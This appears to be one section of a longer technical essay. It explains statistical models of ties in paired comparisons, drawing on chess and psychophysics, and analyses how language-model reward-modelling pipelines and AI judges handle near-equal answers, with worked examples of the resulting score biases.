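Direct comparisons on real data are scarce. Daniel Shawul reported on the computer-chess forum TalkChess that he and a co-author had compared three models of draws and that Davidson's fitted chess results best, but the post gives no figures. Chess is also an imperfect guide to labelling, because a draw results from play between two opponents, while a labeller may declare a tie because they can't see a difference. Rao and Kupper had the latter situation in mind.

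### Order effects

Presentation order can affect a comparison. A taster may favour the first of two samples, and in chess the player with the white pieces moves first. Davidson and Robert Beaver added order effects to paired-comparison models in 1977. In the version from David's 1988 textbook, which Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, sets out, the three weights for a game in which i has white are

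λ_i e^(α/4), λ_j e^(−α/4) and ν√(λ_iλ_j).

The two adjustments cancel in the geometric mean, so the tie's weight does not change. The log-odds between the wins become d + α/2. Ties are now most common when d = −α/2, where the player with black is slightly stronger and this offsets the advantage of playing white. If labellers always see one answer first, we cannot tell from a single pair whether they prefer that answer or its position. Showing each pair in both orders lets us estimate α.

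Glickman fitted an extended version of this model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. For two evenly matched players of average strength, α was 0.363, so white won 54.5% of the decisive games. Having white was worth about 32 rating points.

### Choosing among more than two items

Firth and colleagues extended Davidson's model to cases where a labeller sees three or more answers at once and can name several joint winners. Three items give seven possible outcomes: three with a single winner, three with two tied winners and one with all three tied. The probability of a single winner is proportional to its strength. The probability of a tie among t winners is proportional to δ_t times the geometric mean of their strengths, with a separate parameter δ_t for each size of tie. Among outcomes with a single winner, the probabilities still follow Luce's axiom.

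For three equal items with δ_2 = 2 and δ_3 = 3, the single winners have a total weight of 3, the two-way ties 6 and the three-way tie 3. Labellers would therefore name one winner a quarter of the time, two winners half the time and all three a quarter of the time.

The rule about points also applies here, with tied winners sharing the points equally. Firth and colleagues illustrate it with four players who meet in groups of three, with six points awarded in each contest. B wins outright against C and D. A and C then tie ahead of D, B and D tie ahead of A, and finally A, B and C all tie. The points are 5 for A, 11 for B, 5 for C and 3 for D, and the fitted model reproduces these totals exactly. Standard software can fit the model, and Firth and colleagues included it in the R package PlackettLuce, which also handles rankings with ties at any position.

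### Ties that depend on strength

In all the versions of Davidson's model so far, two weak items tie as often as two strong ones with the same gap in strength. Chess draws do not follow this pattern, as the games from 1850 to 2006 already showed. Draws are the most common result among top players, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026), and Glickman argues there that counting them as half-wins may leave elite ratings stagnant. In *Paired comparison models*, he first examined 19,453 games between masters whose ratings differed by at most 200 points. Controlling for the rating difference, he found that draws became more likely as the players' average rating rose, especially among the highest-rated players.

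Glickman's model therefore replaces the constant ν with

ν_ij = exp(β_0 + β_1 (r_i + r_j)/2).

A positive β_1 means that stronger pairs tie more often. White's advantage may also grow with the average score, at a rate α_1. With these changes, the odds of a White win against a Black win still don't depend on the tie parameters. One can also still add the same constant to every score without changing the probabilities, because adjusting β_0 and the order effect can offset the shift.

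In the US Open games, Glickman estimated β_1 at 0.120, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.138. Without white's advantage, the fitted formula gives a draw rate of 24% between two players rated 1500, 28% at about 1850 and 34% at about 2200. All three rates are well below the 50% implicit in Elo's method.

Glickman also compared models using the deviance information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, with lower values better. The full model scored 43,821, against 44,553 with a constant ν and 44,658 for David's model. The criterion seems unreliable here, although these differences far exceed the 2 or 3 points usually taken to favour a model. Removing α_1 alone raised the score by 265, yet the interval for α_1 ran from 0.000 to 0.074, so the parameter should hardly matter. When Glickman ignored the players' earlier ratings and left out white's advantage, the model with a constant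 ν scored better, at 54,121 against 54,254. The narrow interval for β_1 is better evidence that draw rates rise with strength.

Players may also agree to draw for reasons unrelated to strength. Edwards describes a model by Robin Hankin in which an imaginary third player, the "draw monster", wins every drawn game. Hankin used it to study whether Soviet players had colluded by drawing with each other and saving their efforts for non-Soviet opponents.

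A developer cannot infer from the chess estimates which sign β_1 would have for chatbot answers. Two excellent answers may both satisfy a labeller and lead to a tie, as two strong players often draw. But labellers may also judge two useless answers equally bad, and enough ties of this kind would make β_1 negative.

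## What do language-model training pipelines do with ties?

A developer needs data that record ties to fit the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, but most datasets for training language models don't record them. Both *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use pairs of a winner and a loser, so ties must be removed at some point between labelling and computing the training loss.

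### How each treatment enters the loss

Give each pair a label z, equal to 1 if the first answer won and 0 if the second did. With d as the first answer's score minus the second's, the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is

L = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d).

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap d is σ(d) − z, and training moves d in the direction that lowers the loss. A win for the first answer (z = 1) therefore always pushes d up, but by less as σ(d) approaches 1.

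Dropping a tie removes its term from the total loss. Splitting sets the label z to ½, so the loss's slope becomes σ(d) − ½ and training pulls the reward gap d towards zero. Forcing requires the labeller to choose 0 or 1 for a pair they would have called a tie. If labellers pick at random between equal answers, their labels average ½ and have the same effect as splitting, with more noise. If they tend to pick the longer answer or the one on the left, the reward model learns that bias.

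Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend the idea of splitting to graded replies. On a five-point scale, "slightly better" might become z = 0.75, and the loss is then lowest at a gap of log 3, about 1.10. Their method assumes that the labels for a pair average to the share of people who prefer the first answer. They therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer this answer. This gives the number a definite meaning, but annotators must guess other people's opinions as well as form their own.

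### Two systems that kept the tie button

In an early demonstration of learning from human comparisons, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equally good (a tie), or say that they could not compare them (an abstention). The team gave ties a label of ½, splitting them evenly between the two clips, and left abstentions out of the database.

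Christiano and colleagues also ran experiments with an artificial labeller that knew the true reward. In Atari games where points are rare, both clips often earned nothing, and the labeller then reported indifference. The researchers remark that such ties are still quite informative for training the reward model, provided they are not too common.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) treated ties in the same way. It describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. The researchers collected around 21,500 comparisons in which labellers rated one answer better, worse or equally good overall. They trained the reward model with ties as 50% labels and counted ties as half a win when they evaluated the system. By that count, people preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. The same figure could come from 56 wins and 44 losses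 in a hundred comparisons, or from 30 wins, 18 losses and 52 ties.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains with the standard Bradley–Terry loss and calls ties "undefined" under that loss. To reproduce an earlier method whose data included ties, the paper adds a penalty on the squared score gap of tied pairs. For small gaps, this is nearly the same as splitting, because the loss above is approximately log 2 + d²/8 at z = ½. For large gaps, the split loss grows only linearly, so the squared penalty pushes the two scores together much more strongly.

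### Grades of preference instead of ties

Meta gave annotators no tie option when it collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last rating combines near-ties with what might otherwise be abstentions, and annotators who used it still had to choose a response.

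The team used the grades to set a margin m and subtracted it from the gap, as in the later HelpSteer2-Preference experiment:

L = −log σ(d − m).

The team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, and also smaller margins of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The lowest grade has a margin of 0 in both sets, so the loss treats a hesitant choice as an ordinary win. The term σ(d − m) is also the Rao–Kupper probability of a win with threshold m, but this loss has no corresponding term for ties.

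The margins made little difference. On the helpfulness test, the reward model matched the annotator's choice 62.5% of the time without margins, 63.0% with the small ones and 62.9% with the large ones. Agreement varied far more with the grade. The final helpfulness model matched the annotator's choice on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs and 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs. In the lowest grade it matched on 54.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

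*Llama 2* attributes this decline to annotators' subjectivity and reliance on nuanced details, and argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. It also reports that the share of pairs in the lowest grade rose sharply over the weeks of collection. The chat models were improving, so annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. A developer who discards near-ties will therefore tend to lose a larger share of the labels as the model improves.

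### Discarding the weaker preferences

For Llama 3, Meta kept a four-grade scale that made annotators choose a winner even when they saw no difference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training both the reward model and DPO on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better", and discarding pairs with similar responses. This removed the two lower grades, including the forced choices. The team also removed the margins, because they helped less as the amount of data grew, so the two upper grades counted equally as wins.

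The description of this rule does not include the share of comparisons it removed. The Llama 2 results allow a rough estimate of what the same rule would have cost there. On the Llama 2 safety test, the safety reward model's accuracy was 64.5% overall, 76.3% for "better" and 55.3% for the lowest grade. Suppose that the overall figure is an average over all test pairs and that a share s of them had one of the two upper grades. Those pairs had an accuracy of at least 76.3% and the rest at least 55.3%, so

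64.5 ≥ 55.3 + (76.3 − 55.3)s,

which gives s ≤ 0.44. Llama 3's rule would have removed at least 56% of these comparisons. The same calculation for the helpfulness test gives at least a third. The loss in the full dataset was probably larger, because the tests took 1,000 comparisons from every weekly batch, while the later batches were bigger and contained more near-ties.

Anthropic had filtered its data similarly. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, quotes a 2022 paper in which the company's researchers kept a comparison only if the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest grade available. They weighted the remaining comparisons equally and included no ties.

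Filtering has some experimental support. When Chen and colleagues added near-equal pairs to the data for ordinary DPO, labelling the slightly better answer as the winner, translation and summarization got worse. This shows that such pairs can do harm when the loss treats them as clear wins. It is weaker evidence that ties contain nothing useful, because labelling a near-tie as an ordinary win describes it poorly. Liu and colleagues object that Meta had already paid for the annotators' time on the judgements it discarded, and that merging the upper grades also loses information.

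An experiment with MultiPref, a dataset in which annotators marked each preference as clear or slight, suggests that the strength of a preference is useful for training reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on estimates of preference strength as well as on which response won. When the estimates came from agreement between annotators, a model matched the Bradley–Terry baseline's score on RewardBench with about 30% fewer pairs. Response time worked poorly as an estimate, so the gain depends on a good estimate of strength.

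Meta could also get a usable pair from two poor answers. When annotators compared messages in which Llama 3 used tools such as a search engine, they could edit one if both had major problems. In other comparisons, annotators could improve the response they had chosen, which produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. Editing takes more work than marking both answers as bad, but it gives the model an example of a better answer.

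### Pairs chosen so that they will not tie

A pipeline can also drop near-ties before anyone compares the answers. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, who sampled several responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst for DPO. This left the more closely matched pairs out of the data.

For their own translation experiments, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as the clear preference pair, which is one of the 496 pairs that 32 translations can form. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 32 are on average 4.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two translations picked at random.

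Discarding the extra candidates wastes no human labeling, because the method doesn't need labels for them. However, choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also selects for the reward model's largest errors. A response may rank first because it is excellent or because the reward model overrates it, and sampling more responses creates more chances for overrating.

### Ties made out of disagreement

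A dataset can contain ties even if no annotator could report one. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons for the chip company NVIDIA, with three to five annotators for each. The annotators had the same reply options as in HelpSteer2-Preference, which were grades from −3 to −1 if the first response was better, grades from 1 to 3 if the second was, with no 0 for a tie, and a reply that neither response was valid. *HelpSteer3-Preference* excluded a pair if even one annotator gave that last reply.

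For each pair, the team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, excluded the pair if these were more than 2 points apart, and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. The public release includes pairs with an average of zero, but the team did not train its reward models on them.

Under these rules, a zero can arise only when all three remaining annotators said "slightly better" but split two to one over which response was better. This is because ratings on opposite sides of the scale are at least 2 points apart, and exactly 2 only if they are −1 and 1. In every pair used for training, the three remaining annotators had named the same winner.

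The number of annotators also affects how often zeros occur. If two responses are equally good and each annotator picks one at random as "slightly better", three annotators split two to one 75% of the time, which gives a zero. With four annotators, the team would keep the three matching ratings after a three-to-one split, so only an even split gives a zero, which happens 37.5% of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so the result is never a zero. Adding annotators therefore makes an equal pair more likely to enter training with an apparently unanimous winner.

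Annotators in different parts of the project also used the scale differently. Scale AI collected the ratings for general, science and coding tasks, which cluster around "better" for one side or the other. Another company, Translated, collected the ratings for multilingual tasks, which cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. If the first explanation is right, the number of ties in a dataset depends partly on which company hired the annotators.

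The table below sorts the pipelines by what the labeller could answer and what the developers did with near-equal pairs.

| Pipeline | Possible replies | Treatment of near-equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Either clip, equally good, cannot compare | Split ties and dropped abstentions |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Better, worse, equally good | Split ties |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Grades of preference | Dropped ties and the weakest preferences |
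| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Four grades, the lowest including "unsure" | Forced a choice and kept it as a win |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | Four grades | Forced a choice, then dropped similar pairs |
| Qwen2, 2024 | None, as a reward model scored the responses | Dropped everything between best and worst |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, 2024–2025 | Six grades, neither valid | Forced a choice, then dropped averages of zero |

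Most of these examples come from older systems or from models with public weights. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data in 2025, but the table does not show how these companies treat near-equal answers today.

Benchmarks for reward models give developers little reason to change how they handle ties. RM-Bench takes an answer from a strong model and inserts errors into a copy, sometimes by changing a single word. JudgeBench also pairs correct with incorrect responses. Both measure how often the reward model scores the correct response higher. A reward model that gives very different scores to equally good answers loses no points on such pairs.

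### How often do AI judges declare a tie?

Developers increasingly use language models as labellers, and can give them a tie option too. To check the AI labels in its dataset, *TaP* (2025) had people compare 300 pairs of responses and choose "Response A Win", "Response B Win" or "Tie". In up to seven of the 300 cases, a model in effect abstained by giving a reply with no valid preference, and the researchers excluded that reply from the comparison with human labels.

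Tie rates vary widely between judges. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked 12 open-weight models which of two arguments was stronger, or whether they tied. The models judged 13,952 pairs on each of three qualities: logic, rhetoric, and dialectic, meaning how well an argument helps to resolve a disagreement. One prompt contained only the question, another added an example of each reply, and a third listed criteria and told the model to think step by step. Human labellers had called 14.4% of the pairs ties for logic, and the table shows the corresponding rates for some of the models.

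| Judge | Plain question | With examples | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| Llama-8B | 21.8% | 2.1% | 34.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 50.7% | 11.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama-70B | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.9% | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Command-R-104B | 12.4% | 28.0% | 6.0% |

Adding examples almost eliminated Mistral-7B's ties but more than doubled those of Command-R-104B. The effect also depended on the question, since Mistral-7B with examples still declared a tie in 63% of pairs when judging dialectic. These models are older than today's best judges, which may be steadier, but a tie rate measured with one prompt is clearly a poor guide to the rate with another.

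Llama-70B agreed with people on 53% of labels, more than any other model, but it hardly ever declared a tie and so missed nearly all the pairs that people had called equal. A developer who picks the judge with the highest overall agreement may therefore get one that in practice makes forced choices.

Fewer ties do not necessarily mean better judgements. When examples reduced Mistral-7B's ties for logic to 1%, the model chose the second argument in 94.6% of pairs. For rhetoric, it chose the first in 85.3%. Most of its extra decisions therefore seem to have depended on the order of the arguments. Averaged over the three qualities, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.22 when it used the criteria and declared mostly ties, but at only 0.08 when it had examples. With examples, the correlation varied widely between qualities.

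With so many ties, how they are handled can determine whether a ranking is possible. Mistral-7B made only 1,108 decisive comparisons using the criteria for logic. The dataset has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, and the models compared only arguments on the same topic, so linking all the arguments within each topic takes at least 1,251 comparisons. If the researchers had dropped the ties, some arguments would have had no connection to others on their topic, and the Bradley–Terry model could not have placed them on a common scale.

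Ocampo and colleagues instead replaced each tie with two comparisons, one won by each argument. Each tie then counts as a full win for both sides, twice the weight it has when split into half-wins. For a pair with 40 wins, 10 losses and 50 ties, half-wins give 65 to 35 and a score gap of 0.62, while full wins give 90 to 60 and a gap of 0.41.

The researchers asked each model about every pair three times and recorded the majority reply, or a tie if there was no majority. This rule produced some of the ties, but it cannot explain the highest tie rates because at most 7.75% of the labels changed between runs.

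A judge's preference for one position creates a similar problem. To detect it, a developer can show each pair in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its verdicts conflict, and the developer can delete the pair or call it a tie. Entering both verdicts as separate comparisons gives each answer one win, which has the same effect as Ocampo and colleagues' treatment of ties.

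If Mistral-7B, when given examples, still chose the second argument for logic 94.6% of the time after the order was reversed, it would contradict itself on at least 89% of pairs. Recording these contradictions as ties would fill the dataset with ties even though the judge almost never declares one, and they would not be evidence that the arguments are equally good. Deleting the contradictory pairs avoids that mistake but leaves at most 11% of the data. Keeping both verdicts at least lets later users distinguish the contradictions from ties the judge declared.

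## What do dropping, splitting and forcing do to the learned scores?

Whichever treatment a developer uses, the Bradley–Terry model sees only wins and losses. The effect on the scores is easiest to work out for a single pair with so many labels that chance no longer matters. Let z̄ be the average label, which is the share of wins credited to the first answer. Training settles where σ(d̂) = z̄, so the fitted gap d̂ is the log-odds of the labels, log[z̄/(1 − z̄)]:

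dropping: d̂ = log[ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ]

splitting: d̂ = log[ (P(i beats j) + ½P(tie)) / (P(j beats i) + ½P(tie)) ].

How far d̂ lies from the true gap d depends on how the ties arose.

### If ties come from a threshold

In the Rao–Kupper model, the ratio of the two win probabilities is λ_i/λ_j times (λ_j + θλ_i)/(λ_i + θλ_j). Taking logarithms gives the result of dropping:

d̂ = d + log[ (1 + θe^d)/(θ + e^d) ].

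The extra term has the same sign as d, so dropping ties exaggerates every gap. This happens because the tie option removes a larger share of the weaker answer's wins. At a gap of 1 without a tie option, the stronger answer would win 73% of comparisons and the weaker 27%. With a tie option and θ = 3, the stronger answer wins 48% and the weaker 11%, so the stronger answer loses about a third of its wins and the weaker about 60%. The exaggeration grows with the gap but never exceeds log θ, which is 1.10 here.

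For splitting, put the three probabilities over their common denominator and add half the tie to each win. The numerators become

λ_i[θλ_i + ½(1 + θ²)λ_j] and λ_j[θλ_j + ½(1 + θ²)λ_i].

Their ratio gives

d̂ = d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ].

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) derived this result for labellers forced to choose (Theorem 4.3 of *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*). The extra term now has the opposite sign to d, so splitting shrinks every gap, by at most log[(1 + θ²)/2θ], which is 0.51 when θ = 3.

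The proportional distortion is largest for small gaps. Let t be the tie rate between equal items, (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). Dropping multiplies gaps near zero by 1 + t, and splitting multiplies them by 1 − t². These factors are 1.5 and 0.75 if equal items tie half the time, and 1.33 and 0.89 if they tie a third of the time. Under this model, splitting therefore distorts small gaps less than dropping does.

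Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that the shrinkage matters at realistic gap sizes. They cite ten reward models that another team trained on a public Anthropic dataset, where the average gap was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of pairs. With θ = 3, splitting would shrink a gap of 0.6 by 24% and a gap of 2.94 by 16%.

They also simulated labels from a known reward function, with ties broken at random, and trained the same network with and without a tie outcome. The average error in the learned gaps was larger without the tie outcome, by 0.021 at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10. These differences are in the predicted direction but tiny. Under the formula, a true gap of 1 shrinks by 0.64 at θ = 10, so either most gaps in the simulation were small or other errors affected both networks.

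### If ties follow Davidson's model

Because the odds between the two wins are λ_i/λ_j in Davidson's model, dropping ties gives d̂ = d exactly, however common ties are. Splitting gives

d̂ = log[ (2e^(d/2) + ν)/(2e^(−d/2) + ν) ],

which at ν = 2 is d/2, the halving found earlier. The following table works through a true gap of 1, with parameters for which equal answers tie half the time.

| True model | First wins, per 1,000 | Ties | Second wins | Gap after dropping | Gap after splitting |
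|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 475 | 415 | 109 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 2 | 387 | 470 | 143 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At other values of ν, splitting multiplies small gaps by 2/(2 + ν), but when the true gap d is very large, the learned gap approaches d/2 + log(2/ν). The error therefore has no upper limit, unlike the error under Rao–Kupper. As the gap grows in Davidson's model, wins for the weaker answer become rare much faster than ties do, so nearly all of the weaker answer's credit eventually comes from ties counted as half-wins. In the Rao–Kupper model, ties and wins for the weaker answer become rare at the same rate.

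Statistical software often splits ties anyway. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the widely used BradleyTerry2 package, calls the half-win method "crude but simple". It reports that in several of its example datasets, the results closely matched those of more sophisticated analyses after a simple rescaling. Rescaling works when splitting ties shrinks all score gaps by nearly the same factor. Under Davidson's model with ν = 2, the factor is constant, and under Rao–Kupper with θ = 3, it rises only from 0.75 for tiny gaps to 0.85 at a gap of 3.

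Under Rao–Kupper, a tie weight between dropping and splitting recovers the odds λ_i/λ_j exactly. If each tie counts as a fraction c of a win for both sides, the numerators become λ_i[θλ_i + (1 + c(θ² − 1))λ_j] and the same expression with i and j swapped. When c = 1/(θ + 1), both brackets equal θ(λ_i + λ_j) and cancel, leaving odds of λ_i/λ_j at every gap. With θ = 3, each tie counts as a quarter of a win for each side. The totals in the first row of the table are then 579 and 213, and the log of their ratio is 1.00.

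The remedy requires knowing θ, and it is wrong if Davidson's model is true. Quarter-wins would change the gap in the second row to 0.66. A developer who doesn't know which model holds can at least fit the scores twice, once with ties dropped and once with ties split. Under either model, the true gap lies between the two results or equals the larger one.

### Forcing depends on how labellers break a tie

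If a labeller who would have reported a tie has to choose, the resulting label depends on what the labeller does next.

Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that annotators who would have called a tie choose by a fair coin toss when forced to pick an answer. Half of the would-be ties then go to each answer, so with many labels forcing has the same effect as splitting, and the Rao–Kupper gap of 1 becomes 0.77. Under this assumption, every conventional dataset without ties understates its gaps. They propose correcting the gaps by applying the formula in reverse.

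In the threshold model, a labeller who calls a tie has still perceived a difference D, but one too small to report. If the labeller, when forced to choose, goes by the sign of D rather than tossing a coin, the first answer wins whenever D is above zero, which has probability σ(d). Forcing then recovers the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the correct gap of 1.00. Applying the coin-toss correction to these labels would inflate that gap to about 1.29.

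A conscientious labeller might also reread both answers until one seems better, much as chess players of the 1820s and 1830s replayed drawn games. Edwards shows that if a draw has probability p, player i eventually wins with probability P(i beats j)(1 + p + p² + …) = P(i beats j)/(1 − p). This is player i's share of the decisive games, so replaying has the same effect as dropping draws. If labellers have a threshold and perceive the answers afresh at each reading, the gap of 1 becomes 1.47.

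So three ways of following the same instruction produce score gaps of 0.77, 1.00 and 1.47. Davidson's model includes no perception that could break a tie, but it rests on a choice axiom under which removing the tie button leaves the odds between the two items unchanged. Forced choices would therefore give a gap of 1.00, the same as dropping ties.

All these cases assume that irrelevant features, such as length, don't affect how labellers break ties. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 0.3, θ is 3, and undecided labellers pick the longer answer 70% of the time. The longer answer then wins 54% of the forced comparisons, so the fitted gap has the wrong sign. Dropping or splitting the ties would keep the answers in the right order.

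### Do people guess when they see no difference?

Psychologists have tested this since the nineteenth century. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow tested whether there is a least perceptible difference, below which people can only guess. They served as their own subjects. An apparatus pressed on one man's fingertip, and the other man either added a small weight and then removed it or did the reverse, in an order set by shuffled playing cards. The subject had to say which had happened and rate his confidence from 0 to 3. A zero meant that he preferred neither answer, so that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

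These zero-confidence answers are close to what a labeller might report as a tie. In the three series of trials for which the paper gives counts, they were right 62%, 70% and 67% of the time. Guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time, and with more than 700 such answers in each series, chance cannot explain the difference.

We can also use the counts to test the three rules for breaking ties. We treat every zero as a tie and every other answer as decisive, fit the Rao–Kupper model to the shares, and predict how often the forced answers should be right overall. The last two columns below give the predictions if the subject follows the sign of the same faint perception, and if his odds of being right match those of his decisive answers, as the choice axiom implies.

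| Subject and added weights | Zero confidence | Right overall | Predicted: coin toss | Predicted: same perception | Predicted: odds of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 15–60 g | 63% | 70.5% | 63.1% | 73.8% | 85.2% |
| Jastrow, 15–60 g | 57% | 77.2% | 65.9% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Jastrow, 5–20 g | 93% | 67.9% | 52.5% | 71.8% | 86.1% |

The same-perception rule comes within four percentage points each time. The coin toss predicts 7 to 15 points too few right answers, and the choice axiom 10 to 18 points too many. The calculation is rough because it pools trials with different weights, and the two subjects were the experimenters. But it suggests that when people cannot tell a difference, their forced choices still contain much of the information that a threshold hides.

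More recent work also finds no sign of a floor. In *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, Sanford and Halberda (2023) describe their experiment in which people briefly saw two groups of dots and judged which had more. With 50 dots against 51, they were right 51.3% of the time, slightly but reliably above chance. Separating the corresponding Bradley–Terry gap of 0.05 from zero by two standard errors takes about 6,000 judgements, which may be why smaller studies had reported pure guessing. Sanford and Halberda add that awareness may still have a threshold, so people can feel that they are guessing while doing better than chance. The students and members of the public they surveyed tended to believe that performance falls to chance below some limit. That belief may also make the coin-toss assumption seem more natural than it should.

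García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, take the opposite view. In their model, an observer whose perceived difference falls in a middle zone is truly undecided and, if forced to choose, guesses, often with a bias towards the first or the second item. They point out that forced-choice data cannot show whether observers are ever undecided, because a model with biased guessing and a model without indecision can fit the same data almost equally well. Gustav Fechner, a founder of psychophysics, had allowed a third reply and split the undecided answers, counting each as half right and half wrong.

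They propose allowing the third reply again. In 2,000 simulated experiments, each with 40 trials at 11 stimulus levels in both presentation orders, three replies gave more accurate estimates of the model's parameters than forced choices did. The simulated observers guessed when undecided, so the experiments measure how much accuracy is lost by forcing a choice if people guess, but they don't test whether people do. Their view is also consistent with Peirce and Jastrow's data if people are truly undecided over a narrower range of differences than they rate zero. Peirce and Jastrow acknowledged that a subject who answered zero might have had a faint preference without noticing it.

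A bias towards the first answer need not distort the average win rate if presentation order is random. Suppose undecided labellers pick whichever answer comes first 70% of the time. With θ = 3 and a true gap of 1, the better answer wins 77% of comparisons when shown first and 60% when shown second. The average is 68%, the same as if undecided labellers flipped a fair coin. Randomizing the order can't remove a bias towards longer answers, because an answer is the same length in either position.

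### Preferences between identical products

In food research, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*, updated in 2025, allows either a forced choice or a "no preference" option. Under forced choice, the 2012 edition requires assessors to choose a sample even if their selection is random, so a recorded choice may be a guess but isn't necessarily one.

People don't always use a "no preference" option when it is offered. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, tested over 2,000 consumers to measure how often people state preferences between supposedly identical products. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, describe it as well established that a sizeable proportion do so even when they could reply "no preference".

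Any model with noise predicts some such replies. With θ = 3, half of all comparisons between identical items produce a winner, because the two perceptions differ by more than the threshold. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020) argue in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* that consumers also lean towards stating a preference, so tests overestimate how many people have one. They examine tests that present two identical products along with a different one, which lets researchers account for this bias.

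Labellers may therefore still force themselves to choose when they have a tie button, which can make dropping ties less harmful. If half of the labellers who should report a tie toss a coin instead, each answer gains, on average, a quarter of a win per would-be tie. With θ = 3, this is the fraction c that removes the bias, so dropping the remaining ties gives the correct gap of 1.00. Nobody should count on such a coincidence, but it shows that the tie rate alone is not enough to predict how biased the scores will be.

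There is little comparable evidence for chatbot answers. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 54.7% of comparisons in the lowest grade of preference. This is above chance, so something systematic probably guided some of the annotators' choices. It could have been a faint sense of quality or a habit such as preferring longer answers. The agreement rate can't separate these two explanations because, unlike in an experiment with weights, there is no correct answer to check against.

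### When the errors matter

Dropping and splitting both preserve the order within a pair, because under either model the fitted gap has the same sign as the true gap and grows with it. With enough labels, the bias therefore does not affect a developer who uses the reward model only to pick the better of two answers. A test of whether people prefer either product also remains valid, because the fitted gap is zero when the true gap is zero.

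Even such a test can go wrong if an analyst handles ties carelessly. The market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham warn against splitting "no preference" replies in proportion to the stated preferences. Suppose 48 of 100 people prefer product A, 32 prefer B and 20 have no preference. Dropping the 20 leaves a 60:40 division among 80 people, and A's lead is 1.79 standard errors. Proportional splitting keeps the 60:40 division but counts all 100 people as having chosen, so the lead rises to 2.00, above the usual cut-off of 1.96. Splitting the 20 evenly gives a lead of 1.60. Baumgardner and Tatham recommend a test that keeps all three replies, and note that it gives almost the same result as dropping the ties.

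Gap sizes matter once reinforcement learning or DPO uses them. If every gap were scaled by the same factor, a developer who tunes β by trial would unknowingly compensate for it, but no setting of β can correct a factor that varies between gaps or between kinds of prompt.

Suppose two prompts each have a pair of answers with a true gap of 1. One is a factual question on which labellers rarely report ties (θ = 1.5), and the other is a request for a poem, on which they often do (θ = 6). If Rao–Kupper holds, dropping ties gives learned gaps of 1.19 for the factual question and 1.69 for the poem, while splitting them gives 0.96 and 0.52. With ties dropped and β = 0.1, the best language model would favour the better poem over the worse one about 150 times as strongly as it favours the better factual answer over the worse one, though the true gaps are equal. Dropping therefore pushes the language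 model hardest where labellers are most reluctant to choose, and splitting pushes it least there. A real reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so it would partly average these errors and spread them to other answers.

The errors can reverse a ranking when labellers compare some items only through intermediaries. Suppose models A and B lie 3.00 and 2.85 above a reference model. Labellers compare A with the reference directly, but B is connected to it only through two intermediate models, in three steps of 0.95. With θ = 3 and ties dropped, A's fitted lead over the reference is 3.98. Each of B's steps becomes 1.40, which gives B a lead of 4.20 and ranks it above A. More data on the same pairs would not correct this, because dropping ties stretches several small gaps by more in total than one large gap. Splitting ties errs in the other direction and would widen A's lead over B from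 0.15 to 0.36.

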